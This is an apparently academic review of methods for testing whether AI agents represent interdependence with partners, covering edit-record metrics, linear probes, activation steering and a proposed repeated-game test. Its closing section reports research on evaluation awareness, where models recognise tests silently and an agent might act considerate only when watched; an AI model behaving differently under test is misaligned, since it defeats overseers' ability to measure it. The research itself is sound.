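When agents work on a shared document or program, researchers can also look for interdependence in the record of changes. *Teams Without Teams* (Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien, 2026) developed several measures based on such records and tried them on people, using more than 10 million edits to 52,437 medical articles on Wikipedia.

The interdependence share is the proportion of edits that build on a version by someone else. Suppose a new article has five edits, by Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana and Cleo, in that order. Ben's first edit builds on Ana's version, Ana's second builds on Ben's, and Cleo's builds on Ana's. Ana's first edit builds on nothing and Ben's second builds on his own, so the share is three out of five, or 60%. Reciprocity is calculated from the pairs in which at least one person has built on the other's version, and is the proportion of those pairs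 in which both have. Ana and Ben have built on each other's versions, but Ana has not built on Cleo's, so reciprocity is one out of two.

In months when an article had at least 11 edits, the interdependence share was roughly 24–36%, whether the article was moderately or extremely busy. The proportion of edits made within six hours of someone else's rose much more with activity, from about 10% to 45%, so the two measures capture different things.

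It is less clear that the share measures dependence. Each Wikipedia edit starts from the latest version of the whole page, so an editor who corrects a comma in the introduction counts as depending on the previous editor, even if that person only added a table at the bottom. Two editors who ignored each other and saved their work equally often, in random order, would score about 50%. The measure also doesn't require that one edit made the other possible or that the result improved the article, whereas Biswas and colleagues' constructive interdependence has equivalent requirements for the soup kitchen.

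The share also misses some real dependence. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues left out edits that undo someone else's work, although these are among the clearest responses one editor can make to another. They also left out discussion pages, where editors may agree on who does what. An editor who leaves a section alone because a colleague is already working on it produces no edit to count. The team says the next step is to check the measures against surveys, observation or experiments.

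The method could be applied to AI agents that edit shared code, since it needs only a record of who did what, when, and to which earlier version. A tester can also rerun an agent's step with the earlier contribution removed, which is impossible with Wikipedia's past editors. If Ben's agent makes the same edit whether or not Ana's agent has added its table, the edit did not depend on the table, even though the interdependence share would count it.

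## What can be found inside the model?

A tester can also remove or alter an internal state of a single agent. If a language model goes light because some internal state represents its partner as the copier, then changing that state should change the move. The tester first has to decide what would count as such a state, then find it in the model's activations and change it.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

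The fuel gauge in Ana and Ben's car represents how much petrol is left. The needle moves with the fuel level, Ana stops at a petrol station when it is low, and if it sticks at half full, she runs out on the motorway. An internal state of a model represents a dependency if it has the same three features:

- It carries information about the dependency. Someone who knew the state could tell whether the partner will retaliate.
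- It affects behaviour accordingly. When the state changes from "copier" to "always light", a selfish agent starts going heavy.
- It can be wrong. The state may indicate "always light" when the partner is the copier, and the agent then makes the matching mistake.

Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of that proposal. First, Harding ties each representation to a particular task, but the paper argues that a state that represents something should help to explain behaviour across many tasks. This objection seems right for interdependence, since an agent that registers its partner as vengeful should be careful with both the shared machine and the shared car. Second, the paper denies that the possibility of error belongs among the criteria.

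A tester should look for error whether or not it is part of the definition of representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information is always true, while a representation may not be. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. When an agent is right about its partner, its good move might come from the internal state or from something else in the record of the game. When the internal state is wrong about the partner and the agent makes the mistake that fits it, the state is a much better explanation of the move.

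Philosophers also disagree about how much behaviour should count. Shea's *Representation and Agency* distinguishes two views. Instrumentalists hold that to have a representation is to show a certain pattern of behaviour, so an agent that adjusted correctly to every partner would represent them whatever was going on inside it. Realists hold that representations are real internal states. Shea argues that realists need an extra requirement for agency, because a system could have such states and still constantly undermine itself. For example, it might buy petrol for Ben's trip and then drive around until the tank was empty.

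Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start from behaviour in many settings. Their main worry is that a probe can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. For example, Ana may plan her week as if Ben will refuel the car even though she doubts he will. A probe that separates "Ben will refuel" from "Ben won't" would give the same reading whether she believed it or only accepted it. To tell the difference, a tester has to vary the evidence, which should change what Ana believes, and the stakes, which should change only what she is willing to accept.

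Friedman and Duede think behaviour should suggest what to look for inside a model, though they don't reject internal methods. In their example, scientists studying electric fish discovered a mechanism for filtering signals only after watching how the fish caught prey. The second criterion above already gives behaviour a large role, but the example of the agent that goes light out of habit shows that behaviour alone is not enough.

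### Training a probe and checking it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers how its partner responds.

1. The model plays many machine games, half with the copier and half with the always-light partner. Each game includes an early heavy round, so the record reveals which partner it is.
2. Just before the model chooses a move, the researcher records the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, h, which the researcher labels "copier" or "always light".
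3. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the partner is the copier: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the copier and low for the other partner. The language model itself does not change.
4. The researcher tests the probe on games that it did not train on.

This is a linear probe because it uses a weighted sum. If it identifies the partner in 90% of the new games, the model may have registered the partner, or the probe may have learned to sort the games on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the model represents.

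Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which use random labels, to measure the probe's own contribution. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could learn to label a verb just by recognising the word, without any information about grammar. So the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the text to match and trains the same kind of probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

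In the machine game, partners might have names that recur from game to game. The control would give each name a random label. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 2 points, and it may have memorised the names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe has found the relevant structure or an irrelevant feature.

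The control has to match the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the possibility that a probe succeeds only by reading a state's position in the chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives every state at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. In a repeated game, the researcher would use the same controls with round number in place of position.

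Control tasks can mislead, too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe got 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The method assumes that only the probe can have learned the random labels, but even a simple probe can look up a word's label if the activations clearly identify the word.

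High selectivity doesn't show that the model computed anything from its input. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) notes that if different inputs always produce different activations, anything that can be extracted from the input can also be extracted from the activations. A powerful probe could therefore compute from the stored record that the partner copies, even if the model never did. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe simple and by training a second probe directly on the input. If the second probe does equally well, the information is no easier to extract from the activations than from the input.

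A probe can pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use the information, just as a fuel gauge hidden behind a panel still tracks the fuel even though Ana can't use it.

### Three ways to alter activations

To find out whether the information makes a difference, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does.

- In patching, they run the model on two inputs, such as a game against each partner, and copy activations from one run into the other. If the move changes to fit the copied activations, something in them affects the choice.
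- In steering, they add a multiple of some direction d to the activations: h′ = h + αd. The direction can be the probe's own weights. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) traces one form of this method to work published in 2023.
- In projection, they remove whatever part of the activations lies along d: h′ = h − (h·d)d, where d has length 1. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h·d is 3 and h′ is (0, 4). This tests whether the behaviour depends on that part.

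Any edit can disturb a network, so the researcher should compare each edit with one of the same size in a random direction. Failed edits, such as those to gpt-oss-20b in Okcu and colleagues' maze, are also hard to interpret because the model may store the same information in several places.

### Plans that change when researchers edit them

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found internal plans that pass this kind of test. They studied a neural network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is not a language model, and nobody built a planning procedure or a model of the puzzle into it.

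For each square, some probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or that the agent would never enter it. Others predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square. Probes with just 160 parameters did far better on the activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes that usually led boxes to targets, though often with mistakes. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

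Next they built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route, and a direction pointing down the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way:

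| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each set of levels consists of 25 designs in eight orientations, so the levels are less varied than their number suggests. But the agent finished each successful level by following a plan the researchers had given it, even though a better one was available. This is strong evidence of all three features of a representation. The agent represented how its actions would change its surroundings, which is part of what interdependence requires, but the boxes made no choices in response.

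In a language model, a similar approach has produced weaker evidence. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate text grids to a goal square. They trained probes to identify what was in each square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was correct about 39.1% of the time, and a more flexible one 75.7%. The flexible probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but the map it produced was imprecise.

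Some of the model's wrong turns might make sense if it was following this blurred map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. But about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues reply that picking one most likely position for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. The decoded maps matched more moves when they allowed several possible positions, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. Comparing the decoded maps with maps blurred at random would be useful.

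A probe also decoded the model's plans. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of its first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, though by then the model had probably written down its plan.

Patching gave no clear evidence that the model used the decoded map. The team replaced the model's activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid text or at the last token before the move. Patching single layers at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The information is available at those tokens, but nobody has shown that the model acts on it there.

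In behavioural tests where the grid contained a key but no door, the model still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A map alone would not explain this behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from other games that keys lead to progress.

### What a model registers about its opponent

None of these mazes contains another player. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies the same methods to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

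- In two-action games like the machine game, with random payoffs, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer.
- In a form of poker with three players and twenty cards, the opponents' cards were hidden.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. The players each give a one-word clue and then vote on who doesn't know it.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the hidden facts just before the models chose, and separately asked the models to state the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The models' answers were more accurate only for the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

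The evidence that the models represent more about their opponents than they can report is weaker for the opponent's strategy than for the opponent's type or the game's Nash equilibrium. A similar probe trained on the raw record of the game did almost as well on strategy, but stayed near chance on the other two. The strategy is little more than how often the opponent has chosen each action, so the activations may have contained just the record.

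Probes were less accurate when working out the opponent's type took more steps. One experiment used them to identify which of two types the opponent was. For the larger models, accuracy was above 75% when the prompt stated each type's strategy, but below 65% when the strategies also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue". When the prompt gave only the types' payoffs, accuracy was about the same or lower still, and sometimes close to chance. This is a serious weakness for an agent that has to predict a new partner's behavior from the partner's incentives.

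The models also made poor use of what they had registered. In 1,000 two-action games, the best reply to the decoded opponent strategy would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much more, because a model that chooses the better action with 99% probability still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. A better measure sets random play at 0% and the best reply to the opponent's real strategy at 100%. On this scale, Llama scored 34.4%, and acting on the decoded strategy would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

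Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. Swapping the labels showed that they preferred the letter itself, not whichever action came first.

Another part may be a reasonable response to the prompt, which told the models that players might adapt their strategies, though the opponents never did. In the machine game, an agent that expects its partner to adapt has reason to choose light use even when heavy use is the best reply to the partner's next move. The researchers' measure would count that as a failure to act on a belief. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without first writing out any reasoning.

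To test whether the decoded beliefs affect choices, the researchers steered the activations towards a different opponent's strategy. In about 70% of trials in the two-action games (chance is 50%), this moved the model's choices closer to those it made against an opponent that actually used that strategy. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss stayed at about 50%. The decoded direction therefore has some influence on choices, at least in the simpler games. The researchers leave open whether the models turn a good belief into a bad action or act on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

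This is the closest any of these studies comes to altering a model's representation of another player during a game, but it covers only outcome dependence. Because the opponent's strategy in those games is fixed, a model could represent it perfectly without representing how its own move would change the opponent's next one.

Some opponents in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* do respond to the model's moves. The more rounds in which both players defect, the more often the model mistakes its opponent for one that always defects. The third criterion requires a wrong belief like this and an action that matches it. But this evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, and the belief and action are only correlated, so something else in the game's history may have caused both.

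### Editing a game that continues

When the other player responds to an agent's moves, changing a single move can change the rest of the game. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last move, and both have gone light from the start. A researcher then edits the first agent's activations in round 3 only, so that it goes heavy in that round.

If the researcher keeps the old record and asks what the agent would do in each later round, the agent goes light from round 4 onwards, because the record still shows a partner that went light throughout. The agent then switches action twice over ten rounds. If the game instead continues from the edited move, the partner goes heavy in round 4, the agent copies that in round 5, and each keeps copying the other's previous move until the end, so the agent switches eight times. A test that keeps the old record therefore leaves out response dependence altogether.

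In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore let the game continue after each edit. They studied four small open-weight models in ten-round games. In some games, each player could send a one-sentence message before every move. Economists call these messages "cheap talk" because they are not binding and sending them does not directly affect payoffs. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one called Harmony, in which one action is better whatever the other player does.

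The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of this difference comes from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Messages reduced switching by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points in the other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. In five combinations of model, game and story, messages increased switching.

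The constant switching was mostly not a response to the partner. In Harmony, both agents switched moves every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, and in 73% of those pairs they made the same move in each round. Two agents that each copied the other's last move couldn't do this, because they would never switch if they started with the same move and would never match if they started with different ones.

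Lorè and colleagues then looked for a direction inside Qwen and Falcon that keeps play steady in the prisoner's dilemma. They built it as follows:

1. They recorded the activations at the last token before each choice, separating cases where the message stressed mutual benefit from cases where it put the sender first.
2. They averaged each group, giving equal weight to cases where the partner had just cooperated and cases where it had just defected.
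3. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1.

They call the result a "policy-content direction". They removed it by projecting it out of the activations whenever an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote messages. Each altered action went into the history that shaped later messages and actions. They compared each edited game with an unedited one that had the same story and random seed.

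Removing the direction had no clear effect up to layer 18 of 28. At layer 20, it raised the switching rate by 58.1 percentage points in Falcon and 9.9 in Qwen. At layer 22, it raised Qwen's rate from 6.0% to 70.0%. Qwen was still confident in each choice, so the edit had not simply made it act at random.

The effect is impressively large, but the team compared the direction with a random one only when adding it, not when removing it. Removing some other part of the activations might also disturb play.

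The direction doesn't have to be a model of the partner either. The two kinds of message favour different actions, so it may just represent a preference for cooperating over defecting. The second step also balances out what the partner had just done, which removes some of the information that a model of the partner would need. An agent that goes light against everyone never switches, so play can be steady without being suitable.

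In another experiment in the study, the partner's conduct did affect the models. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points when the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 24.3 points when the partner had just defected. A direction meant to capture this reaction would have to distinguish the two cases.

### Altering a belief about someone else

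*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) comes closer to editing a belief about another mind. It uses stories in which a character may believe something the reader knows is false. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could decode the character's belief and the reader's knowledge separately.

Steering towards the character's belief alone made no significant difference. Steering in a direction that strengthened the character's belief and weakened the reader's knowledge improved answers to questions about false-belief stories, while random directions had little effect. The same steering also affected tasks the probes had not been trained on. But it slightly reduced accuracy when the character's belief was true, partly because the models gave more invalid answers, so some of the improvement might come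 from a general tendency to say that the character is mistaken. The models only answered questions, so the experiment can't show whether the steering would have changed how they treated the character.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies small networks with memory that play Overcooked, a soup-cooking game, with a partner. It uses probes to test whether their memory encodes the partner's speed or competence. In a comparison especially relevant to interdependence, some networks trained with the same range of partners but could not influence what those partners did. If only the networks that can influence a partner encode its abilities, then meeting many partners is not enough to produce the encoding. According to the paper's title, models of a partner emerge only when they matter. Decoding a partner's speed from a network's memory would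 still not show that the network uses that information.

A limited search found no study that decodes a model's representation of interdependence as a whole, including both outcome dependence and response dependence, and then alters it. Each experiment above covers part of this, but none edits how a model represents a shared resource or agents that choose alike.

The machine game would be a good place to start. A researcher could train a probe to read whether the partner will answer heavy use with heavy use, then steer the activations towards "copier" or "always light" and let the rest of the game play out. The agent has instructions to maximise its own points and knows that round 10 is the last. The edits should then have these effects:

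| Edit | Move in round 5 | Move in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "copier" | Light | Heavy |
| Towards "always light" | Heavy | Heavy |
| Towards light use in general | Light | Light |

A selfish agent goes heavy in round 10 even against the copier, so the researcher can use that round to tell a belief about the partner from a preference for light use. If steering towards "copier" makes the agent go light in round 10 as well, the researcher has probably found a direction for light use or kindness rather than for a belief about the partner.

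## How can the tests be combined into one verdict?

An agent's moves, answers and activations can each be misleading, so a verdict should use all three, collected from the same game. The test below does this with the shared machine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established benchmark.

### Four versions of the machine game

The test varies two facts about the partner, which gives four conditions. The partner either copies the agent's last move or always goes light. Its points either depend on the agent's choice, as in the original payoff table, or stay fixed at 3 per round. The agent's own payoffs are the same in all four conditions, and the partner is a program, so it will keep copying even when its points are fixed.

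The agent knows that the game lasts ten rounds. The tester scores how often it goes light in the first nine and records round ten separately, because a self-interested agent that understands the copier goes heavy at the end. Different agents should then behave as follows in rounds one to nine:

| Agent | Copier, points affected | Copier, points fixed | Always light, points affected | Always light, points fixed |
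|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes light by habit | Light | Light | Light | Light |
| Self-interested, models the partner | Light | Light | Heavy | Heavy |
| Weighs the partner's points equally, models the partner | Light | Light | Light | Heavy |
| Self-interested, ignores responses | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Weighs the partner's points equally, ignores responses | Light | Heavy | Light | Heavy |

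The self-interested modeller plays as it did in the original game, since the partner's points make no difference to it.

An agent that weighs both parties' points equally goes light when its partner always goes light and the agent's choice affects the partner's points, because the combined total is 6 points instead of 5. If the partner's points are fixed, only the agent's own points matter. An agent with these equal weights goes heavy in just one condition, where the partner neither copies its choice nor is affected by it.

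The last two agents treat every round as if it were the only one. They represent the payoffs but not how the partner responds.

As before, an agent that cares less about its partner stays light with an affected always-light partner only if w, the weight it gives each of the partner's points, is above 2/3. An agent with w = 1/2 cares about its partner but behaves like a self-interested agent.

The tester can estimate w by replacing the 5 points for heavy use against a light partner with another value, t. Light use is better when 3 + 3w is more than t, so w must be above (t − 3)/3. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes prisoner's dilemmas in which t is 4, 5, 6 or 7, which give thresholds of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 4/3. An agent that chooses light use when t is 5 and heavy use when t is 6 has a weight between 2/3 and 1. This method works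 only with the always-light partner. Against the copier at t = 7, even a self-interested agent would have a reason to use lightly in some rounds, because alternating heavy and light use averages 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for staying light.

### What the moves can and can't separate

The two conditions with fixed points are the best test of whether the agent models its partner's response. An agent that does so will go light with the copier and heavy with the always-light partner, whether it is self-interested or caring, so the tester doesn't need to know what the agent values.

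The two always-light conditions test whether the agent takes the partner's points into account. If it goes heavy in both, it may not recognise that the partner is affected, or it may give the partner's points no weight. The tester can separate these explanations by running the game under two instructions, one to maximise the agent's own points and one to maximise the combined total. An agent that understands both facts about its partner should switch from the second row of the table to the third, changing its choice only in the condition with an affected always-light partner. A third set of games with no stated goal would show what the agent does by default.

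An agent that goes light in all four conditions may be ignoring its partner, or it may be returning whatever it gets, since both partners start light. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found behaviour like the second kind in three open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. The models cooperated with each other in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, but when one of them played a smaller model that nearly always defected, both ended up defecting. A tester whose agent always goes light should therefore add a partner that always goes heavy.

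The average rate of light use can also hide differences in strategy. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that two models with identical cooperation rates may follow different rules. An agent that chooses light use in five rounds out of nine might be alternating, or it might have chosen light use in the first five rounds and then stopped, so the tester should also read the sequence of moves.

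### Adding questions, a probe and an edit

The report test needs one question about each fact. The tester can ask what the partner will do next round if the agent goes heavy now, and how many points the partner will get this round if the agent goes heavy instead of light. The right answers differ between conditions, so an agent that always gives the same answer will be wrong half the time.

Asking an agent questions can change how it plays, so the tester should use three separate sets of games. In the first, the agent just plays. In the second, it answers the questions before playing, and in the third it answers them afterwards. Only the first set counts towards the action test. If the agent models the copier's response only in the second set, the questions probably prompted it to do so.

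For the internal test, the tester trains a probe to detect whether the partner copies. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' study, a probe identified the opponent's history with 100% accuracy at every layer, but they had built the two kinds of history to be completely different, so the result shows only that the opponent's moves were present in the activations. The machine game has the same problem, because the copier sometimes goes heavy and the always-light partner never does, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a heavy move. To prevent this, the tester can add a partner that goes heavy at random, as often as the copier does, and check that the probe can distinguish it from the copier.

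The tester then edits the activations along the direction the probe found. In the fixed-points conditions, this should make the agent treat each partner as if it were the other.

An edit can have a large effect without changing a belief about the partner. In Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos set the activations' component along one direction, at one layer, to a range of values, which moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. But the model's late internal surge towards cooperation disappeared when neutral words replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the direction may have more to do with those words than with the partner. They then derived the direction again from three fresh samples. Each new direction differed from the original, and setting the component along it in the same way raised the probability to no more than 51%. A tester should also derive the direction from several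 sets of games before trusting it.

### What each pattern of results permits

The table below covers response dependence and uses the two conditions with fixed points. "Play adapts" means the agent goes light more often with the copier than with the always-light partner.

| Play adapts? | Answers about the partner's response | Internal test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Probe succeeds, edits change play as predicted | The agent represents the response and acts on it |
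| Yes | Right | Probe succeeds, edits have no effect | The agent acts on the response, but perhaps not through what the probe found |
| Yes | Wrong | Probe succeeds, edits change play as predicted | The agent acts on something it can't report, or it misread the question |
| No | Right | Probe succeeds | The agent has the information but doesn't use it well when choosing |
| No | Right | Probe fails | The agent may work out the answer only when asked, or the probe may have missed it |
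| No | Wrong | Probe succeeds | The information is present, with no sign that the agent uses it |
| No | Wrong | Probe fails | There is no evidence that the agent represents the response |

Averaging the three tests into a single score would be a mistake. An agent that answers perfectly but doesn't adapt its play would get the same average as one that adapts its play but answers very poorly, although the first would be much riskier to put in charge of a shared machine.

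The tester can draw up a similar table for outcome dependence, using the two always-light conditions, the instruction to maximise the combined total, the question about the partner's points and a second probe. An agent may pass on one kind of dependence and fail on the other, so the verdict should include a separate result for each. The design does not cover correlated choice or shared-environment dependence, though the tester could add shared-environment dependence by letting heavy use wear the machine out for both parties.

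### Let the agent explore before scoring it

Some agents will have to find out which partner they have. A sensible agent may try one round of heavy use to see what happens, which would count against it in a test that rewards light use.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called WorldTest that offers a way around this problem. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can restart the environment as often as it likes and decides when it is ready for the second phase. It then gets an explicit goal in a changed version of the environment, and only this second phase is scored. In the machine game, the agent would play unscored practice rounds before the ten scored rounds.

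Warrier and colleagues built 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, and all three have an equivalent in the machine game:

- The agent fills in a hidden part of a scene. In the machine game, it would work out a missing move by the partner.
- The agent spots when a rule changes. Here, it would identify the round in which the copier stops copying.
- The agent brings about a target arrangement. Here, the target might be for the partner to go heavy in round five.

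The last task is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how the agent values points. An agent that understands the copier will go heavy in round four. With the always-light partner, it should say the target is impossible.

Warrier and colleagues tested five AI models from 2025, and people did better than the models on every type of task. The comparison favours people because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one. But the models also explored differently. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds, whereas people restarted at least once in every world. Models also tended to keep using rules they had learned after later evidence contradicted those rules.

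An agent may play the same way with both partners because it never tried a heavy round in practice, so the tester should read the practice record before drawing a conclusion. Warrier and colleagues leave environments with several agents to future work, but *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma detected a change in their partner's strategy within a few rounds, though they adapted less well than people.

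### Checks and sample size

Even a clear pattern could come from an accident of wording. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* argues that researchers should study AI agents by systematically disturbing their behaviour, as well as by measuring outcomes. Five changes would be informative here:

- New names and stories. The machine becomes a well or a delivery van, with the same payoffs. The agent's choices should stay the same.
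- Reversed labels. The tester calls heavy use "cooperate" and light use "defect", and also swaps the order of the options. An agent that follows the payoffs will ignore both changes.
- Partners learned from experience. In half of the games the instructions describe the partner, and in the other half the agent has to discover how it behaves. An agent that adapts only to described partners may be able to use a model without being able to form one.
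- Irrelevant reminders. A note that someone serviced the machine last week should have no effect. Neither should a reminder to consider the partner's points when those points are fixed.
- Basic competence. The agent reads the payoff table, recalls the last round and names a valid move. If it can't do this, its failure says little about how it models other agents.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes two of these precautions. It presents the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between investing in a green project and investing in a blue one, and it includes a quiz, on which every model answered all the questions correctly. A limited search found no study that adds irrelevant reminders to a game of this kind.

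The tester also needs enough games. Suppose there are 50 per condition and the agent goes light about half the time. The standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies by chance, is then at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

Treating the nine rounds of every game as separate observations would make the error look smaller. But the moves within a game depend on one another, so it is safer to count each game once. For the difference between two conditions, the errors combine to

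√(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10.

A gap of 20 percentage points between conditions would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance. A real gap would have to be about 28 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The test would be sensitive enough to detect an agent that closely follows one of the predicted patterns, because those patterns have gaps of 100 points. Halving the error would take 200 games per condition.

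The 50 games could consist of five stories, two orders for listing the options and five repeats of each combination. If behaviour varies a lot between stories, the real uncertainty is larger than 0.07, because five stories are a small sample of the stories the tester might have written.

### Games the model already knows

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall what players usually do instead of working out what to do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by changing the wording of a game with the same payoffs as the machine game. The three larger models they tested cooperated in 100% of rounds when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36–52% when they were called "Circle" and "Square". Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the game and in about half when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

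These models played copies of themselves, so it's unclear from the rates whether they would have adapted to a scripted partner. But the rates do show that a tester who used only the familiar labels would have measured the models' reaction to the labels' wording.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models on familiar experiments, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. But across all the experiments, presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or setup did so in 56 of 111.

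In another version, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was the better choice in every round. One model, Qwen3-32B, never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. The payoffs gave it no reason to defect, but last-round defection is the standard pattern in the ordinary game, both among people and in textbooks. So a heavy move in round ten of the machine game is weak evidence that the agent understands the copier can no longer respond.

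One remedy, based on Bin Tareaf's method, is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the machine game, heavy use could score 2 points against a light partner and −1 against a heavy one, so that light use is always better. An agent that understands the game will then choose light use with both partners, even in round ten. Asking models whether they recognise the experiment is less helpful, because their answers did not predict their behaviour in Bin Tareaf's study. All twelve models in that study were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may recite remembered answers less often.

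### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it realises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it judged a randomly chosen test to be more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

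A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading barely predicted which responses did contain one. So a tester can't rule out awareness just by reading the agent's reasoning.

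The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which altering this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of testing the blind spot of any behavioural instrument.

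In the machine game, awareness is a bigger problem for conclusions about values than for conclusions about understanding. An agent that wants to appear considerate could go light whenever its partner's points are at stake, just as a caring agent would. When the partner's points are fixed, neither move is kinder, so the agent has less reason to pretend, and it would still need a model of the copier to adapt correctly.

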